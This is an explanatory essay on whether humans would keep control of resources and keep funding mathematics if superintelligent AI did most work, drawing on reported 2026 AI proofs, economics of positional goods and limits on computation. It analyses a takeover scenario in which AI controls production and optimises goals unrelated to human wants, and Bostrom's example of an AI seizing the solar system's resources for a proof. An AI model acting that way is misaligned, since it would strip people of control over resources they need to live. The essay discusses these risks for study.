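# Whether humans would keep control of resources in a post-scarcity world where superintelligent AI does the mathematics and everything else

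## Why mathematicians are asking who will decide what gets funded

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that does every cognitive task, including mathematics, better than any human or group of humans. Nobody has built it. If it were built and took over most of the world's work, the world could become extremely rich, but whether humans would still decide how to use that wealth is an open question. The wealth would consist of resources, which are the things anyone must use up or occupy to get something done, such as energy, matter, land and computing hardware, along with the money that buys them. Every AI system depends on compute, which means computing hardware and the running time it supplies.

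Pure mathematics earns little by itself, so it continues only while somebody wants it and can pay for it. It is also one of the first academic subjects in which AI has produced work that rivals that of experts. Over 2026, many mathematicians moved from asking whether they would keep their jobs to asking who would decide which research gets funded.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

Mathematicians can check a machine's proof by reading it or by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer tests every logical step. A successful Lean check is very strong evidence that a formal statement is true. Mathematicians still have to compare the formal statement with the problem they had in mind, and the check does not show why the statement is true.

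The first AI result that many mathematicians counted as major came in May. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had conjectured a limit on how fast the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart can grow as one adds points to a plane. An internal model at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, constructed arrangements with more such pairs than this unit distance conjecture allows. Experts checked the result in the ordinary way. The Canadian mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would have accepted it for any journal "without hesitation", and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard helped to prepare a human-written version, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) that a week later human mathematicians used the same technique to settle an unrelated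 question, the sum-product problem.

In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's model Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. The conjecture holds that if a map built from polynomials never flattens space around any point, then another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample is a formula, so anyone can test it by calculation. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney explains in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of reporting by the Guardian, that mathematicians quickly understood this one and saw that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. He contrasts it with Alpöge's next result, on Hadamard matrices (square grids of plus and minus ones whose rows are all perpendicular). That result was also a huge advance, but it came with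 no indication of how Claude had reached it.

At the start of August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. One was an example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite representation can approximate. The result connected earlier papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who soon published a simpler version that also went further. Their paper amounts to a close expert check of that result, but not of the other nine.

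OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, together with a Lean version. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have produced two different proofs.

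OpenAI's largest release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. The company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and many of the proofs came with Lean versions, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI has since retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, a mathematician notes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026). OpenAI also says that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that people should treat this claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the results.

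Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists compared the Lean code with the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

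The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On November 20 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written only in Lean and 17 million lines long. It has had the most thorough formal check of the year. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separate programs had validated the proof. The communities' certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims a stronger, generalised version.

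Human understanding lags far behind. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement historic and expected that reaching a rigorous human understanding would be arduous. It has not decided whether to award the prize. Claude did not work alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes Alpöge's expertise as playing a major part in repeated attempts until near the end, when he could no longer keep up with the model.

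### How mathematicians answered

The International Congress of Mathematicians met in Philadelphia in late July, before most of this had happened. Tsimerman received a Fields Medal there, perhaps the highest honour in mathematics, and announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said he expected AI to become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do" very shortly. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he said he expected this within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears preparing them for a career that may not exist.

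Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who received a Fields Medal at the same congress, took the opposite view. Deng expects people to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in the technical details, and mathematicians to keep revising what counts as a detail as AI improves. History partly supports him. Computers took over much of the work that mathematicians once called research, and mathematicians moved on to problems that computers couldn't solve. But this can continue only while such problems remain. According to Understanding AI, Tsimerman replies that people first said a machine that can talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that wins school contests would never do research.

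Events since July favour Tsimerman, at least on solving problems. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that AI would solve any further Millennium problem by the end of the year. Both estimates, reported in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, now look far too cautious. The evidence on building new theory is less clear. Thom, who worked through the non-sofic group, told The Washington Post that the new concepts there came from people engaging with the AI's proof. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI thought in the summer that the evidence was consistent with AI's originality either having a ceiling or having none.

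In early August, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" at a meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices. In his worst case, which could happen without anyone intending it, AI produces so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human experts, and human expertise in the subject disappears. He considers this unlikely. He has also imagined a happier outcome, in which a library holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides to explain them. Mathematicians would set to work there at once, asking questions until they understood the answers. The machines are equally capable in both scenarios, but only in the second do people still have the means and the motive to learn what the machines have found. This is why some mathematicians want institutions to pay for understanding as well as for proofs.

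Others doubt that being second-best would discourage people from doing mathematics. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study recalled that he met people much better at mathematics than he was when he got to graduate school, and was still happy to spend his life on it. In Mint's *Is a proof enough if it isn't beautiful?*, Richard Borcherds, a British Fields medallist, points out that people still play chess although computers overtook them long ago. These examples are reasonable evidence that interest in mathematics would survive, but weaker evidence that professorships would, since amateurs can play chess without funding.

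### From jobs to society

Mathematicians at the congress were already worried about funding. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Quanta Magazine's audience that he was less afraid of AI than of people using it as a pretext to cut graduate places and science funding, and he said the cuts were already happening. Two other scholars pointed to a report in which the White House argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. A government may stop paying people to do mathematics if it believes machines can do it, even if that belief is wrong.

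AI companies, meanwhile, were making large decisions about mathematics for their own reasons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it put its best model and millions of dollars of compute to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Kontorovich thinks theorems have value only because somebody values them. Mathematicians do, and for now so do AI companies, which find them excellent marketing. He expects the companies to need other things to show before long. Revue21's *Maths et IA* (2026) reports that 25 Fields medallists complained in an open letter in September that the companies' goals had diverged profoundly from those of mathematicians. In 2026, the companies put more compute into mathematics than any mathematics department could match, and mathematicians had little say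 in where it went.

There is also no obvious reason why this should stop at mathematics. Sutherland thinks that some AI companies chose mathematics as a stand-in for almost any activity that takes a lot of intelligence, and that mathematicians may be "the canaries in the coal mine". Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, uses the same image for science and society at large, and worries about whether people can ensure that such systems act as humans intend. His comments appear in *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, the Israeli newspaper Globes' account of a BBC report. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as one of the warning signs to expect before an AI takeover.

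The Riemann proof could be a misleading warning sign. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so the same systems might struggle to plan a wedding. Vakil finds discussions of superintelligence less useful than others because people so rarely define the word. Once it is defined, we can ask what would follow if such a system existed, without claiming that one will exist soon.

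### Two arguments about a very rich world

Two lines of thought give opposite impressions of what would follow. Each is a reconstruction, assembled from claims that different people have made separately. The abundance argument is the reassuring one:

1. Once superintelligent AI does the work, the world's output becomes vast.
2. Advanced mathematics costs only a small part of that output.
3. Someone values advanced mathematics.
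4. Whoever values it commands enough resources to pay for it.
5. So someone funds advanced mathematics.

Venkatesh and Borcherds support premise 3 as it applies to humans. The control argument starts from the same technology. In that argument, "optimise" means to steer the world towards whatever scores highest on some measure.

1. AI takes over production, and with it the decisions about what to produce.
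2. What the economy then optimises is no longer tied to what humans want.
3. Humans lose the power to redirect resources.
4. Human life needs resources, such as food, energy and land.
5. So humans may not last.

Tsimerman predicts something like premise 1, but only for mathematics. Extending his prediction to the whole economy is a further assumption. Bridson's worry about human intentions points towards premise 2, but he does not claim it will come true.

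A defender of the control argument can accept the abundance argument's claims that output will be vast, that mathematics will cost little and that some people will love it. The two arguments conflict over premise 4 of the abundance argument, which concerns who controls the resources. If the people who value mathematics can no longer redirect any resources, they cannot pay for it, however small its cost relative to the world's output.

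Premise 4 also doesn't specify who "whoever" is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Every premise of the abundance argument holds in that story, with the AI as the one who wants the proof. Mathematics gets more resources than ever, but nothing is left for people to live on. The abundance argument can therefore reassure humans only if premise 4 is true of humans in particular, which the control argument denies.

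## What post-scarcity means and what stays scarce

Post-scarcity is a condition in which it costs almost nothing to meet ordinary human material wants, such as food, housing and medicine. Resources can still run out in such a world. The word suggests something grander, though, and people who use it may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Basic human wants are cheap to meet.
2. Humans get everything they now want.
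3. Nothing has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource.

Basic wants could easily become cheap to meet, even in a finite world, because they level off. A person can eat only so much, and keeping someone healthy takes a fairly steady amount of care each year, however rich other people are. If output grows a thousandfold and the population stays the same, feeding and housing everyone takes a tiny share of that output.

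It is harder for humans to get everything they now want. With limited resources, this is possible only if their wants are also limited and do not conflict. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want to own the biggest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth can satisfy them both. He also thinks some people have unlimited appetites.

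In a world without opportunity costs, every resource would have to be like air, which is finite but so plentiful that most people give up nothing by breathing it. Mathematics can create a demand for resources that never levels off. One such demand is enough to rule out a world without opportunity costs, because anything used elsewhere could have gone towards meeting it.

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) uses "post-scarcity" for one of the milder futures it considers. In a 2024 review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton explains that Bostrom is more interested in a "post-instrumental" society, where AI could do almost anything people wanted done better than they could themselves, including improving their minds and bodies. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* calls the term "post-scarcity" slightly misleading because physical resources,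 above all land, would still limit an economy run by superintelligence.

Even when a world can provide something cheaply, some people may not receive it. A company can copy a film or a program for almost nothing, but it still charges for it because the law lets it exclude people who don't pay. Similarly, some people could go hungry in a world able to feed everyone at negligible cost, if those who control the food choose not to share it.

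### Why growth leaves some wants unmet

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Even an eightfold rise requires growth of only about 2.1% a year. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn to other things. Relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth.

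Keynes concluded that the "economic problem", by which he meant the struggle for subsistence, might be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. His prediction therefore implies that basic wants will become cheap to meet, but not that relative needs will diminish.

He also imagined people sharing out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week, which has not happened. In a conversation with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom roughly estimated that we work perhaps 25% less than people did then. He said that "greed has triumphed over sloth", with much of the extra money going on luxuries that people buy to outdo one another, but added that people also bought things that improved their lives in absolute terms. The long working week is therefore weak evidence about how much of our spending is rivalry, and better evidence that people keep finding things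 to want as they grow richer.

Fred Hirsch, another British economist, gave a broader account of the things growth cannot supply, which he called positional goods. His 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth* contrasts a material economy, where output per hour of work can keep rising, with a positional economy of things that are scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense, or that get worse as more people use them. In the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, he argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions. As these desires become more important, extra output does less to give people what they want.

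Keynes's relative needs all involve a wish to be superior, but many of Hirsch's positional goods do not. Someone may want a quiet beach without caring whether anybody envies them for it. If a million other people want the same beach, it will not stay quiet, and most of them will be disappointed. This kind of scarcity would therefore remain even if superintelligence removed people's wish to be superior.

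In *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), the journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts Hirsch's basic idea that the supply of some goods has a built-in limit, but says Hirsch took it in a needlessly gloomy direction. The blogger Scott Alexander is more dismissive in his review of *Deep Utopia*. He writes that if the fashionable possession of the far future is a digital token that is scarce by design, people without one will still have planet-sized palaces and eternal bliss.

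Alexander's joke makes a fair point about status symbols. People who lack only a status symbol have little to complain about, and their civilisation has not failed them. His joke is much less convincing for positional goods that people can use to take other things from each other.

### Land, discoveries and political power

Beachfront land is the simplest example of something that would stay scarce. Superintelligent AI might build a house for next to nothing, but it could not put everyone's house on the same stretch of coast. It could ease the shortage by building artificial islands, or by simulating a beach well enough to satisfy many people, but it could not give two families sole use of the same bay. The Economist suggests that in a world with powerful AI but no settlement of space, housing could absorb much of people's enormous wealth, as it already does in rich countries.

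Suppose ten families bid for one house by the sea, and each is willing to spend half of what it owns. If all ten become a hundred times richer, every bid rises a hundredfold and the same family wins. If instead the richest family becomes only ten times richer while the other nine become a hundred times richer, it will lose the house unless it started with more than ten times as much as its nearest rival. It can lose despite being richer because the sale depends on its wealth relative to the other bidders'. The arithmetic is the same if some of the bidders are AI systems.

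Mathematical discovery is partly positional, because only one person or team can be the first to prove a theorem, even though everyone can know it afterwards. There are infinitely many theorems, but in a post that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced in September, Tao says that good, fruitful open problems could become scarce because AI is mining the supply "in a non-renewable fashion". He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has had time to develop. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves, which would damage a centuries-old tradition of open science.

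People can create new contests to replace the ones they lose. Golfers could carry the ball to the hole, but they agree to use a club. Bostrom expects people in a very rich world to set themselves many more goals of this kind. Mathematicians could agree to compete without AI, which would create new, scarce opportunities to be first among humans but would not restore the chance to be the first to settle the Riemann hypothesis.

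Of the three cases, political power is the hardest to dismiss as trivial scarcity. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel notes that Bostrom himself names positional goods and control over other people as things technology cannot give to everybody. If one person gains more say in a decision, other people have less. Schwitzgebel thinks Bostrom underrates how much this matters.

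The problem can arise even if nobody is power-hungry. Bostrom imagines zones where people can take real risks because the machines that would normally rescue them are absent. *Book Review* raises the question of what should happen to someone who enters such a zone, falls into a crevasse and begs for help. However rich people are, they will disagree about whether the law should allow zones where no help will come, and a single law cannot satisfy both sides.

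Losing political power also puts more at risk than losing a beach house. A family that loses its beach house still has somewhere to live, but people who lose all political power can keep their homes only while those who hold it allow them to. Cheap food and housing do not remove this risk, since the people in charge could withhold them or spend the resources on something else.

The number of claimants could also grow. Keynes assumed that the population would not increase much, but Schwitzgebel points out that an AI system able to copy itself could begin a lineage that grows exponentially. He supposes that our descendants use 99.99% of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light, which is still a finite amount. The region's volume grows roughly as the cube of its age, so it becomes eight times larger between its thousandth and two-thousandth years, while a population that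 doubles every century becomes 1,024 times larger. Schwitzgebel does not predict that the resulting competition must be hostile, and he only guesses that futures without competition would be unstable. But if even one lineage keeps growing exponentially, the wealth available to each claimant will eventually fall.

### Why mathematics can use any amount of compute

Intellectual work may stay scarce, along with land and power. Mathematics needs no land and its results can be copied for free, but finding them takes compute, and there is no general limit on how much a result may require.

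The reason lies in the length of proofs. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof, as Lean does. Take one that can handle ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements. Suppose that a computer could calculate a function *f* with the following property: every theorem that is *n* symbols long has a proof of at most *f*(*n*) symbols. The computer could then find out whether any statement is provable:

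1. Count the symbols in the statement and call the number *n*.
2. Calculate *f*(*n*).
3. List every string of symbols up to that length. The list is finite, because the system uses a finite alphabet.
4. Check whether any string on the list is a valid proof of the statement.
5. If one is, the statement is provable. If none is, the statement has no proof, because a provable statement would have had a proof on the list.

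This might take an extremely long time, but it would always finish with the right answer. The British mathematician Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. The modern version of his argument uses computer programs, some of which eventually stop while others run for ever. Suppose a computer could always determine which kind a program was. Someone could then write a program that runs this test on itself and does the opposite of what the test predicts. If the test predicts that the program will stop, it runs for ever, and if the test predicts that it will run for ever, it stops. The prediction is wrong either way, so no computer can always determine whether a program will stop.

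If a program eventually stops, the formal system can prove that it does by setting out every step of the run. If the program never stops, the statement that it stops is false, and a system that proves only true statements will not prove it. A computer that could tell which statements are provable could therefore tell which programs stop. Since that is impossible, the function *f* cannot exist.

Every theorem has a proof of finite length, but no general rule can calculate, from the length of a theorem, how long its shortest proof might be. For example, infinitely many theorems have no proof as short as 2^(2^*n*), where *n* is the theorem's length, even though this function already exceeds 10^308 when *n* is 10. If there were only finitely many such theorems, a programmer could list them in a table and correct the function for those cases, which would produce the general rule that cannot exist.

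Greater intelligence doesn't get round this result, because the result concerns the proofs themselves. A superintelligence might find a proof without trying every string, but it would still need enough time and memory to write the proof down or check it. It could add axioms, which can make some proofs far shorter, but the same argument applies to the enlarged system, provided a computer can recognise the axioms and the system proves only true statements.

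Turing's result does not establish whether anybody cares about the theorems with enormous proofs. Many could be contrived statements about obscure programs. Litt, a mathematician, judges that even basic questions in mathematics have practically unbounded difficulty, but nobody has proved this. The results of 2026 give evidence both for and against his view. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line and Alpöge's proof of it takes millions of lines, although a much shorter proof may exist. A single formula settled the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades.

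### How much searching the Sun could pay for

Energy can stand in for the other resources that a search for proofs would use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, who worked at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, which is a warm room, this gives:

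1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.87 × 10^−21 joules per bit.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, or 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year. A civilisation that captured all of this energy and used it only to erase bits could erase about 4.2 × 10^54 bits a year, between 2^181 and 2^182.

Now suppose the civilisation tries every possible string of 200 bits, the length of 25 characters of ordinary computer text, and erases just one bit for each candidate. There are 2^200 such strings, or about 1.6 × 10^60, so the search takes around 380,000 years. Each additional bit doubles the time. At 214 bits the search would take more than six billion years, longer than the roughly five billion years that astronomers expect the Sun to keep shining steadily.

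This calculation underestimates the work of checking each candidate, since checking a real proof would involve erasing far more than one bit. But it makes finding a proof look much harder than it is, because mathematicians and AI systems use ideas to skip almost all of the candidates instead of trying every string. The figure of 380,000 years therefore can't be used to estimate how hard any particular theorem is to prove.

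Better hardware would also help. Running the computer at 3 K would cut the minimum energy per erasure by a factor of 100, but the same energy would then cover a search of fewer than seven extra bits. Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can, in principle, carry out any calculation reversibly by recording its steps and later undoing them. Such a machine has no fixed minimum energy use per step, but it still needs hardware, memory and time. A quantum computer could search 200 bits in roughly 2^100 steps with Grover's algorithm, which needs only about the square root of the usual number of steps. If each step erased one bit, the minimum energy would be about 1,000 kilowatt-hours, a trivial amount. Searching 400 bits would again take roughly 2^200 steps, as many as an ordinary search of 200 bits.

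With any of these improvements, a civilisation could search much further with the same resources, but it would still run out of energy, hardware or time long before it had proved every theorem. Whether mathematics would compete with other uses of those resources depends on whether anyone wants the remaining proofs. Human mathematicians might be content with as much mathematics as they can understand, which could require fairly few resources. An agent that wanted as many proofs as possible, like the machine in Bostrom's story, would always have a use for more energy.

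Even in a world that could feed and house every human at negligible cost, energy and land would still have to be divided among competing uses. Energy that runs a search for proofs cannot also heat homes, and land under a data centre cannot also grow food. If demand for proofs has no natural limit, how much energy and land goes to mathematics will depend on who has the power to limit it.

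## The argument that a rich world would still pay for advanced mathematics

Pure mathematics is one of the cheapest things a rich society pays for. Mathematicians need salaries, people to talk to and, increasingly, some compute, but not telescopes or particle accelerators. If superintelligent AI vastly increased the world's output, mathematics at roughly its present scale should become easier to afford than ever.

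### What mathematics costs today

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, pays for much of the country's academic mathematics through its Division of Mathematical Sciences. Pierson (2025), in *FY26 NIH, NSF, and AHRQ Budget Developments*, puts the division's budget at about $248 million a year. US gross domestic product (GDP) is roughly $30 trillion a year, so the division receives about $8 of every million dollars, or 0.0008% of GDP. The full cost of American mathematics is higher, because universities pay most professors' salaries. Even if the full cost were ten times the division's budget, it would be less than 0.01% of GDP.

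If output grew a hundredfold and the division kept its share, it would have $24.8 billion a year at today's prices. How much mathematics this would buy depends on whether the money goes to people or machines.

The average NSF research grant, across all fields, pays $192,400 a year. The mathematics division's present budget would cover about 1,300 grants of that size, and a budget a hundred times larger would cover about 129,000. But grants mostly pay for people, whose pay tends to rise with everyone else's. The American economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet still needs four players however productive factories become, so concerts grow more expensive as wages rise elsewhere. If mathematicians' pay also rose a hundredfold, the larger budget would still support only about 1,300 grants.

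The same share of output would support 129,000 mathematicians only if they accepted today's incomes while the rest of the country became a hundred times richer. Some might accept, since today's income could buy a very comfortable life in a post-scarcity world, though it wouldn't buy a house by the sea. Whether or not they did, the country could keep its present number of mathematicians without giving them a larger share of its output.

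### The price of a machine proof

The clearest public figures on the cost of machine proofs come from a test Epoch AI ran in 2026. Thomas Bloom, a University of Manchester mathematician who catalogues the problems Erdős posed, picked 68 of the hardest and most interesting ones that were still open in August. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five AI models each made one attempt at every problem. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and the proofs had to be in Lean.

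OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Each successful run cost between $47 and $1,384. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. The successful runs made up less than $6,000 of that total, so at least 97% of the money went on failed attempts.

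Failures on this scale make the prices that companies announce hard to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on Epoch's test, call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's ten results in August cost about $2,000 in compute, or $200 each. As *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* points out, a full price would also include failed attempts and some of the cost of developing the model. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI has acknowledged that the company tried other major problems without success, but it has not disclosed how many or what those attempts cost.

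Epoch's own figure may overstate the cost of finding a proof, because it includes the cost of writing the proof in Lean. OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem filled 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to formalize a deep result that the paper could cite. The test is also going out of date quickly, because people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

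At $44,000 per solution, the NSF's current mathematics budget would buy about 5,600 solutions a year, and a budget a hundred times larger would buy 560,000. The real numbers would be lower if the remaining problems are harder, and they may be, since Astra made 172 attempts at problems it never solved. But Bloom's catalogue contains only 1,217 problems, so a rich world might run short of good problems of this kind before it ran short of money.

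Premise 2 of the abundance argument, that advanced mathematics costs only a small part of output, therefore seems true for any fixed amount of mathematics. It is false if a buyer wants as many proofs as possible, because a search for proofs can use up any budget.

### Who has paid for mathematics, and why

*Math after AI*, by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, gives a short history of how mathematicians and scientists have supported themselves. For centuries many of them depended on rulers. Archimedes advised King Hiero II of Syracuse, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici family supported Galileo. Medieval universities mostly taught, and states began to pay scientists for pure research only after royal academies and research universities appeared, from the seventeenth century onwards. Other mathematicians and scientists had day jobs or private money.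 Fermat practised law, Newton worked at the Royal Mint, Lavoisier collected taxes and Darwin was rich.

Barak argues that since these arrangements have changed before, they can change again. His history is good evidence that mathematics can outlast any one source of money, but weaker evidence that people will pay for mathematics for its own sake, because patrons often got something else in return. Archimedes also worked as a military engineer. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won jobs by beating each other in equation-solving contests, and some kept their best formulas secret to protect their advantage.

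Some modern donors do seem to care about the subject itself. Landon Clay, an American businessman, founded the institute that offers the Millennium prizes. James Simons, a mathematician who made a fortune from a hedge fund, set up a foundation that gives large sums to mathematics and basic science. Premise 3 requires only that someone values advanced mathematics, and a few enthusiasts as rich as these could pay for much of it.

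Investors have put far larger sums into mathematical AI. In 2026 the United States lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics to cuts. In the middle of that year, a number theorist calculated in Boston Review that the market value of the companies behind mathematical AI would pay for 200 places a year for the next 500 years. But a company cannot spend its market value on students, because that value reflects what investors expect it to earn from machines that reason well. The essay describes mathematics itself as a gift economy, in which people share what they understand and cannot sell it.

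The claim that a rich world would pay for mathematics could mean that it would pay for machine proofs that serve science, for machine proofs that somebody wants for their own sake, or for people to do mathematics. Until recently there was little need to distinguish these, because anyone who wanted a new theorem had to pay a person to look for it. With superintelligence, a buyer could get new theorems without employing mathematicians.

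### Proofs that science needs

The programmer Fernando Borretti describes one such world in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*. AI systems do the mathematics, use it to do science, and use the science to do engineering. No human needs to understand any of it, and firms that insist on human understanding lose out to firms that don't.

Heavy spending on mathematics in this world is not evidence for or against human control, because any optimiser has a reason to pay for proofs that help it reach its goal. An AI system whose only goal was to build as many data centres as possible would need better algorithms and chip designs, and it would pay for the theorems behind them. An AI system that faithfully served people would do the same.

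It might even pay for mathematics with no obvious use. Barak stresses that it is hard to predict which research will find applications. In 1940 the British mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. Number theory now underlies much of the cryptography that protects the internet, and satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. An optimiser that took this history into account would support some speculative research as an investment, even if it did not value mathematics for its own sake.

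However, usefulness would not justify funding everything that mathematicians care about. The essay in Boston Review, written before Alpöge's proof, argues that computer calculations had already confirmed the Riemann hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose. If so, a purely practical optimiser had no need for a proof of the most famous conjecture in the subject. Its only reason to look for one would have been the chance of finding methods it could use elsewhere.

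### Proofs for their own sake

At the prices Epoch found, someone on an ordinary income with a few hundred dollars to spare could pay for a serious attempt at an open problem out of curiosity. The abundance argument is very persuasive here, because an attempt requires only one such person, and a richer world should contain many more of them.

The argument holds even if humans become useless as collaborators. Borretti expects AI systems to develop better mathematical taste than people, so a human who chooses their problems will get worse results than one who gives them a proof checker, tells them to have fun and pays for the compute. He means this as a bleak prediction for mathematicians, but his example still has a human paying for mathematics.

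The buyer doesn't have to be human either. In Bostrom's story, the buyer is the AI itself, so a steady flow of beautiful theorems could continue whether humans control a great deal or nothing.

### People doing mathematics

Human mathematics depends much more directly on human tastes. According to Boston Review, the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career when he learned that people could earn a living by playing. People who want the pleasure of finding a theorem still have to do the mathematics themselves, even if a machine can supply the theorem.

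Chess is the usual evidence that such an activity can survive superhuman machines. Borcherds draws the comparison, and Barak adds that chess is thriving. Borretti takes this argument more seriously than the other consolations he rejects, but he thinks chess differs crucially from mathematics because it is self-contained. A better chess engine does not help anyone understand planetary orbits or design a drug, so there is little to gain from replacing human players with machines. Mathematics has such uses, so a machine that is better and cheaper than a mathematician is worth buying.

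The example of running suggests that this reply proves less than Borretti wants. Vehicles are faster than people and extremely useful, and nobody now employs runners to carry messages between cities. But people still enter marathons and pay to watch the Olympic 100 metres. Vehicles replaced runners in jobs that existed for the sake of the result, while running continued as a sport.

This is only partly reassuring for mathematicians. Much of their funding comes from governments that hope for useful results, so they may have more to lose than chess players did. They would also struggle to replace it with ticket sales, since very few people can follow a research proof, compared with the millions who can enjoy a sprint. Companies currently offer mathematicians good money to help train AI models. The Boston Review essay quotes an email offering professors $185 to $400 an hour for this work. But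 a company has no reason to keep paying for this help once its models can improve without it.

Teaching is another possible source of income. Barak expects it to matter as much as ever, while Borretti expects AI systems to teach better than people do. If Borretti is right, human teachers would have to rely on students who prefer to learn from a person.

Litt's library of proofs is a useful test of what remains once machines have done all the proving. It is based on "The Library of Babel", a 1941 story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a library that holds every possible book of a certain length. Nearly all of the books are gibberish, so finding a proof among them would be as hard as searching through every string of symbols. In Litt's library, guides can find any proof and the proofs are free, so a society that wanted human mathematics would have to pay only for the readers'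 time and living expenses. If Litt is right that mathematicians would eagerly set to work there, the demand for human mathematics does not depend on machines being bad at it.

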